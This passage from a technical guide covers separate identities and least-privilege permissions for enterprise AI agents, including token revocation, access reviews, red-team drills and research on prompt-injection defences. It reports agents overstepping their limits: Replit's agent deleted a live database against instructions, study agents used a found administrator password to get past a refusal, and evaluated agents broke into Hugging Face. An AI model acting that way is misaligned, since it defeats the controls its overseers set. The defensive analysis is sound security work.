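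Entra uses continuous access evaluation, in which the directory notifies the target service when an account changes. If an administrator disables an account, for example, the service then refuses tokens that would otherwise still be valid. The method is based on the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, an OpenID standard for exchanging such notices.

According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, continuous access evaluation for software identities covers only requests to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities. The program also has to request a token that supports it. The notices cover service principals that an administrator disables or deletes, or that ID Protection rates as high risk. In Graeber's logs, the agent's Graph token supported continuous access evaluation, so agent identities can apparently get such tokens, though he didn't test whether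 Graph would refuse one before it expired.

An administrator can also trigger the process by marking a service principal as compromised, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains. A separate Conditional Access rule has to stop the service principal from signing in again. For agents, the "Confirm compromise" button sets the risk to high, but new tokens are likewise blocked only if a rule acts on that risk level.

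The security company ERNW tested how widely Microsoft's own services support early refusal for users and published the results on its blog, Insinuator. Of the 740 services whose tokens the researchers could inspect, 33 (about 4.5 per cent) supported it. Azure Key Vault and Azure Storage, which agents often use, showed no sign of support. Other companies can't add early refusal to their own applications, because Microsoft offers no public interface for it. The invented firm's ledger would therefore accept an agent's token until it expired, unless someone removed the agent's permission in the ledger itself.

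The delay in these tests varied by service. SharePoint and Teams usually refused a token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to 5 minutes and Graph took anywhere from seconds to several minutes. Rules that restrict tokens to certain networks always took effect immediately. Insinuator measured each case only three times, always with users' tokens, so these results are rough guides. Microsoft also supports network rules for software identities at Graph, so a rule that limits an agent to its host's network could stop a thief there before anyone noticed the theft.

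When both the program and the target support early refusal, Microsoft may extend the token's life to between 24 and 28 hours, so a stolen token can work for longer. Suppose a thief copies such a token, the firm disables the agent 240 minutes later, and the target takes another 5 minutes to start refusing the token. The thief could use it for 245 minutes, compared with at most 60 for an ordinary token. If nobody notices the theft, the token could work for up to 28 hours. Only 7 of the 33 services in the tests issued these longer tokens, so the firm should check the expiry time in a token from each of its own agents.

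Refusing a token before it expires also does little against someone who has the credential, because the program that requests a token chooses whether it can be revoked early. Insinuator notes that a thief with an unbound refresh token can request an ordinary token, which can't be revoked early. A thief with the blueprint's credential could presumably do the same.

### Access reviews and departing sponsors

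Most agents need to be retired because their work has ended, not because of an incident. Microsoft recommends that sponsors confirm every 6 to 12 months that each agent is still needed and properly configured. The sponsor should see the agent's effective permissions and recent use, because a sponsor who sees only a name will probably approve the agent. If the sponsor doesn't respond, Microsoft suggests considering the agent for retirement.

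Between reviews, Microsoft recommends searching every quarter for orphaned agents, those with no sponsor, outdated records or no recent activity. Entra can automate part of this. Entradiff describes a preview policy that notifies an agent's owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Quarters last 90 to 92 days, so the policy could disable an agent that runs once a quarter just before its next run. The firm should exempt such agents or give them a longer inactivity limit.

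When an agent's sponsor leaves, the firm should hold a separate review of the agent. Microsoft says Entra's automated workflows can notify the firm when a sponsor leaves or changes jobs. By default, Entra then passes sponsorship to the departing sponsor's manager, according to *Control 2.26*, a third-party guide to governing agents. The manager may not know what the agent does, so someone still has to check whether the firm needs the agent. When a technical owner leaves, the firm should also replace any blueprint secret that person could have copied.

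### Deleting an agent and what it leaves behind

It is safer to disable an agent for a full cycle of its work before deleting it. If year-end statements fail during that time, an administrator can turn the agent back on with its permissions intact.

Deletion in Entra is reversible for 30 days. When an administrator deletes a blueprint, Entra also deletes the agents under it, but Microsoft says this can take hours or days. Once the agents are deleted, restoring the blueprint principal doesn't bring them back, so someone has to restore each one individually. Entra's own clean-up process makes these deletions, but it looks suspicious in the audit log because it appears as an application called "Delete Agent Identities Task" with no identifier.

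On Google Cloud, a deleted agent's grants stay in the access policies, so Google tells customers to remove them by hand when they retire the agent. Leftover grants clutter every later review, and a hurried administrator may copy them all to the replacement agent, including permissions the old agent never used.

Other leftover forms of access still work. An outside service will still accept the agent's API key, and a vault may still hold it. The agent may also have a local account in an application that never checked the directory, or a consent that lets it renew its access. Whoever retires the agent should go through its inventory record, cancel each credential where it was issued, and close the record only after every system on the list has refused a test request.

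## Testing whether separation contains a failure

### An acceptance test for direct access

The invented firm has three agents and 10 pairs of system and permission, so a full test of its separate identities consists of 30 attempts. Each agent needs only the pairs in this table:

| Identity | Mailbox | Ledger | Customer records | Tickets | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Read | Read, write | None | None | None |
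| Support agent | None | None | Read | Read, write | None |
| Coding agent | None | None | None | None | Read, write |

The systems should allow 8 of the 30 attempts and refuse the other 22. On the old shared account, 24 of them would have succeeded, because each agent had all 8 pairs. If the firm runs the test before the migration, it will have a baseline of 16 unnecessary successes to remove.

The tester should get a token for each identity and send the requests directly, using harmless test records. Asking the agent to try is a weaker test, because a language model may decline a request or pick the wrong tool even when its account would allow the request.

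A request can fail without being refused. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes an experiment in which hostile agents tried to export data from a test system. They exported nothing, but all 90 of their export requests went to an address that didn't exist, so the failure can't be attributed entirely to the defence. To rule this out, the tester can first send each of the 10 requests from an account that has the permission. If a request works from that account but fails for the agent, the agent's lack of permission caused the failure.

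Each of the 8 actions that should succeed also needs to be paired with a similar action that should be refused. For example, the invoice agent should be able to enter a draft invoice but not change a supplier's bank details, and to read supplier accounts but not payroll. Without these checks, an agent with full control of the ledger would also pass, even though the firm designed a narrow permission.

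*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between checking each request and ensuring that permissions don't outlast their use. If the invoice agent can write to the ledger only during its payment run, the tester should repeat the test outside the run, when 7 attempts should succeed and 23 should fail. The old shared credential should fail on all 10 pairs at any time.

The test is easy to automate. A firm with 40 agents and 25 systems, each with a read and a write permission, would need 2,000 attempts to cover every combination, and a script can repeat them after every permission change. One attempt per combination is usually enough, because an access rule normally produces the same result each time.

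A passing result means only that the permissions match the list. If someone wrongly listed payroll among the invoice agent's needs, the test would treat access to payroll as correct. Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and found that the enforcement methods all assume an honest policy author and don't address mistakes in writing the policy. The agent's sponsor should therefore approve the list before anyone runs the test.

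### Indirect routes that the test misses

The coding agent would have passed all 10 of its attempts even though it could change the ledger through the deployment pipeline. The ledger correctly rejected the agent's direct requests, but the test did not check what happened to the code the agent wrote.

Other agents can provide similar routes. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing, at the design stage, how the permissions of several company agents might combine across departments and security domains. This analysis can identify combinations that need an approval step or narrower permissions, but it relies on an accurate map of which agents can influence which others.

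Shared data is easy to leave off that map. *Airlock* (2026) describes a smart-home assistant that keeps one memory across conversations. Once the assistant had read a corrupted entry in a planner's schedule, the entry affected every later turn. When nobody intervened, the system carried out 13 affected lamp commands per run after the alert. Stopping the source of the entry would not have removed the bad data already in the memory.

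The invented firm could have the same problem with its tickets. If the coding agent reads tickets that the support agent has updated, a hijacked support agent can leave instructions for it in those tickets. The support agent doesn't need permission to access the repository, because the coding agent already has it.

### A drill with one hostile agent

A firm can find these routes by running a drill in which a tester controls one agent. The tester gets whatever the agent has, including its credential, its tools and the machine it runs on. Security staff respond as they would to a real incident, and the firm measures what the tester reaches before the agent is shut down.

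1. **Set the limits.** The firm chooses an agent, marks test records the tester may change, and agrees a signal that stops the drill. A copy of the live systems is safer if it has the same permissions and connections.
2. **Start the clock.** The tester tries to reach as many pairs as possible, directly and through other agents, pipelines and credentials they find.
3. **Record the response.** An observer notes when someone notices, when they disable the agent, and when each system last accepts a request from it.
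4. **Keep trying after shutdown.** The tester retries every route that worked, including any new credentials or scheduled jobs they created.
5. **Trace what remains.** The firm lists the messages, files and memories that the agent left behind and checks which other agents have read them.

Suppose the tester plays the support agent. These invented times show how the drill separates slow detection from slow refusal:

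| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The tester starts reading customer records |
| 10:20 | An alert reaches the engineer on duty |
| 10:30 | The tester gets a new one-hour token |
| 10:35 | The engineer disables the agent's identity |
| 11:30 | The customer database refuses the token |

The tester had access for 90 minutes. Detection took 20 minutes and the engineer's response took another 15. Access continued for the remaining 55 because a token still worked after the agent's identity was shut off. Removing the agent's permission in the customer database at 10:35 could have prevented those 55 minutes of access.

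If the tester reaches exactly 3 pairs, the drill agrees with the firm's calculation of the support agent's total reach. A fourth pair would mean the reviewer missed a route. Reaching only 2 pairs is weaker evidence, because the tester may have run out of time. Zhou and Zhang recommend evaluating both what the agent did and the unauthorised effects that remain possible.

Shutdown also can't undo everything. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access doesn't recall information a recipient already has, and that cancelling an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. The drill should therefore count records sent outside the firm and payments waiting in a queue, even if the agent lost access quickly.

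*Optional Traps* comes close to a controlled version of this drill. A group of hostile agents attacked a gateway that one legitimate agent was also using, and each agent had its own signed identity. When an agent used a canary, a fake credential planted only to reveal anyone who used it, the gateway automatically revoked that agent's access.

In the engagement that measured these delays, the gateway cut off three agents between 39 and 59 seconds after serving them the bait. It refused all 58 of their later requests while the other agents kept their access. This is direct evidence that separate identities let a defender stop one agent without stopping the rest. The timing depended on the gateway enforcing revocation immediately, so a system that accepts an old token for an hour could not cut agents off this quickly.

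Some of the apparent containment in the experiment had causes other than separation. In one engagement, six agents shared a computer and each averaged only about five language-model turns in three minutes, so they had little chance to do more. In another, the legitimate agent already had the correct key but used the planted one instead and lost its access. A firm that uses canaries should expect to cut off an innocent agent sometimes and should have a quick way to restore its access.

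### Incidents where broad access decided the damage

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, a chatbot product owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Google's Threat Intelligence Group dated the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The tokens let the attackers query support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. They then searched the data for credentials such as passwords and cloud keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

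Drift's connection was already separate from employees' accounts, so a separate identity alone would have changed little. Narrower permissions could have helped. For example, a company that used the chatbot only to collect sales enquiries could have let it create contacts but not read support cases, where customers sometimes paste passwords. Tokens bound to the client they were issued to would also have been harder to use elsewhere.

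The other case involved no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building, even though he had told it to make no more changes. The database contained records on more than 1,200 executives, which Lemkin later recovered. The agent's development environment and the live application used the same database, and the agent had permission to delete its contents. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

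A separate agent identity with write access only to a development copy would have prevented this deletion, because the live database would have refused the command. An instruction not to make changes did not prevent it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. It also recommends keeping the authority to delete backups in a separate administrative domain that the agent can't reach through its normal requests for more access.

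These cases show how broad access can enlarge a theft or a mistake, but not how often it does.

### Experiments on limiting tool calls

Researchers have tested permission limits more systematically by placing a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. Many use *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated tasks in which the material an agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal, and utility under attack is the share in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

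*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against rules on the tool and its arguments. For example, a rule might let an agent send messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material, and can propose changes as the task continues. An ordinary program compares the old and new rules and applies the change automatically unless it would allow a call that the old rules did not, in which case the change needs approval.

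Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark, and from 70.3 per cent to 3.9 per cent on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues say the agents' success at ordinary tasks stayed about the same. In these tests, the system approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. Only 6 per cent of the changes were expansions, so a careful user would have faced few requests.

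Progent's first rules, with no later changes, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. This achieved about 96 per cent of the full reduction, using only limits set before the agent read anything an attacker could have written. The result is encouraging for permissions set in advance, though Progent's rules covered one task at a time and were much narrower than a typical directory grant.

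Another defence in the same study removed whole tools that a task didn't seem to need, but didn't limit how the agent used the rest. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and reduced task success more. Blocking a whole tool can prevent useful work, while allowing it lets an attacker set any of its arguments. Many directory permissions are similarly broad and have the same weakness.

Newer work suggests that AgentDojo can no longer distinguish between the best defences. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared its own system with Progent, using the same language model and manually written rules, and recorded no successful attacks against either. Utility under attack was similar. In banking tasks it was 58.8 per cent for Bounded Agents and 59.7 per cent for Progent, and in office tasks it was 86.7 and 88.5 per cent.

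Some current models resist the benchmark's attacks without any permission limits. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two 2026 models on 20 combinations of banking task and attack, and neither model carried out the attacker's goal. Adding a strict list of permitted payments therefore could not reduce attack success any further. The list did block seven calls that the attacker's text had prompted, but it also lowered ordinary task success from 100 per cent to 80 because it blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee. With so few cases, the zero attack success rate and the 20-point loss are both imprecise estimates.

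Testing with old attacks can make a model look safer than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically generates new attacks, which succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time overall against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, more often than the fixed attack did against the same model with no defence. A filter meant to detect planted instructions stopped the fixed attack completely, but reduced ordinary task success from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully crafted attacks on four models succeeded much more often, in about 91 per cent of cases when agents decided one step at a time and 79 per cent when they planned first.

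Without limits on what the agent can do, attack success rates range from zero to about 90%, depending on the model, the tools and the attacks, so a firm can't assume its own agents would see Progent's 39-point reduction.

Other studies measure excess permissions instead of attacks. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built a system that works out the smallest set of permissions covering an agent's plan. The system added 1 to 6 per cent to running time. They also examined the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude use to reach other applications, and found six configurations that requested more permissions than the advertised tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when it needed only 32. The extra access allowed it to change and delete mail, although it was described as read-only.

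MiniScope asks the user to approve missing permissions. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, the share of requests needing confirmation ranged from 18 to 60 per cent, depending on the type of user. Because the users were simulated, the figures are weak evidence of whether real people would read the requests.

*SkillScope* (2026) found excess privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 agent skills (reusable packages of instructions and code), or about 10 per cent. Its restrictions led to 88.56 per cent fewer actions that went beyond a task's needs, and the study reports that legitimate tasks still worked.

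| Study | Result without limits | Result with limits | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% attack success | 1.0% | Task success reportedly maintained |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% attack success | 3.9% | Task success reportedly comparable |
| aiAuthZ | 0% attack success | 0% | Task success fell from 100% to 80% |
| MiniScope | Attack success not measured | Attack success not measured | 1–6% more running time, plus confirmations |
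| SkillScope | Excess actions at their original level | 88.56% fewer | Legitimate tasks reportedly preserved |

Limits can also harm an agent's work in ways that a task score doesn't explain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a year of internal deployments at one organisation, where agents with too little access made decisions from incomplete information, while broad access let small mistakes have large consequences. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. During a trial, a firm can count how often an agent stops because it lacks a permission it needs.

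### What has been tested about identities

These experiments limit what an agent can ask its tools to do, but none of them tests separate identities in an enterprise directory. Most use one agent or treat several as one. Unlike a directory identity, a limit on tool requests may not restrain someone who steals a credential and calls the target system directly.

No published experiment appears to compare the damage when the same agents share one directory account with the damage when they have separate ones. Researchers also almost never compare isolation and access control with each other on a shared benchmark, according to Rashidi's review. A firm can produce some evidence of its own by running the same drill before and after it splits a shared account.

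The closest controlled test of restricted accounts is *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), which gave agents a database identity that couldn't perform certain operations and examined what they did after being denied. A configuration table contained an administrator's name and password.

In one task, the agent's identity couldn't delete an audit log. In 127 of 288 trials (44 per cent), the agent tried again under a name it had guessed, such as "admin" or "root". The database rejected every attempt. No agent used the real administrator password in that task, because none had found it.

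Across 4,032 trials with restricted identities, an agent's query returned the password 106 times, and the agent then used it 24 times. Most of those 24 cases involved a forbidden change to the database's structure. In these, the agent was refused, searched the tables, found the password and made the change as an administrator.

The restricted account worked as designed, and the databases refused the agent's own identity. Agents that found the password used it in 23 per cent of cases, but that was only 0.6 per cent of all trials. All 24 cases came from two small models, so other models might behave differently. The automatic scoring missed four of the cases, which is a good reason to check the target system's own logs during a drill.

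### Harm within the agent's permissions

Separate identities can't prevent the harm an agent can do with access it needs for its work, and the experiments mostly leave this harm out. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need no more privilege than the user's task. They removed two AgentDojo attacks that persuaded a travel agent to choose a different hotel, because booking a hotel was a legitimate part of the job. MiniScope gives no protection if an attacker makes the agent call another tool within the same permission, or the same tool with different details. The low attack rates therefore don't cover some of the frauds that matter most to a company.

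An agent can also exceed its instructions when no attacker is involved. Rashidi reports a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1 per cent of cases, and found no access-control paper that addressed the problem. Permissions prevent such an action only when it needs access the agent lacks.

Scoped identities help more when an agent can choose between a weak permission and a strong one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes an agent that had to enrol a student. It first used an ordinary tool, but after a temporary service failure it switched to an administrative one that bypassed the usual rules. If the agent's identity had lacked the administrative permission, the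 switch would have failed and the agent could have tried again later.

Vague instructions also make an agent easier to attack. In AutoDojo's banking tests on an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash, attacks succeeded in 66.7 per cent of cases when the user left the most to the agent, compared with 13.9 per cent when the request was fully specified. For the invoice agent, the firm could require a purchase-order number and cap the amount of each invoice.

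### Credentials that agents find

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for prevention because an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't available to it. In the database tests, removing the password from the table would have closed the route that 24 trials used.

Such credentials are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025. Configuration files for MCP servers contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 still worked. The paper also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53 per cent relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth.

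Before a drill, the firm should search everything the agent can read, including database tables and old tickets, for keys and passwords. It should replace any it finds, because deleting the text doesn't cancel the credential.

### Flaws in the software around an agent

A permission is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Rashidi confirmed four publicly recorded and patched vulnerabilities in software that runs or contains coding agents. One of them, in Anthropic's Claude Code, could have let a malicious code repository obtain a user's API keys before the user agreed to trust the repository. Participants in the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin also demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor.

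Home-made restrictions can be weak too. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that researchers collected from GitHub. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A list has to cover every way of achieving the same result, whereas if the agent's identity lacks permission to delete a record, the deletion fails whichever command the agent tries.

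A separate identity still helps if the flaw is in the agent's own program, because an attacker who takes over the program normally gets only that agent's access. It helps much less if the flaw is in the ledger, which might then accept requests from anyone, or in the directory. For example, Silverfort found a directory flaw that let an administrator role take over unrelated service principals.

An agent may also find and exploit a flaw itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached systems they had no permission to use. A firm therefore needs to limit which machines agents with strong hacking abilities can contact, as well as what their identities allow them to do there.
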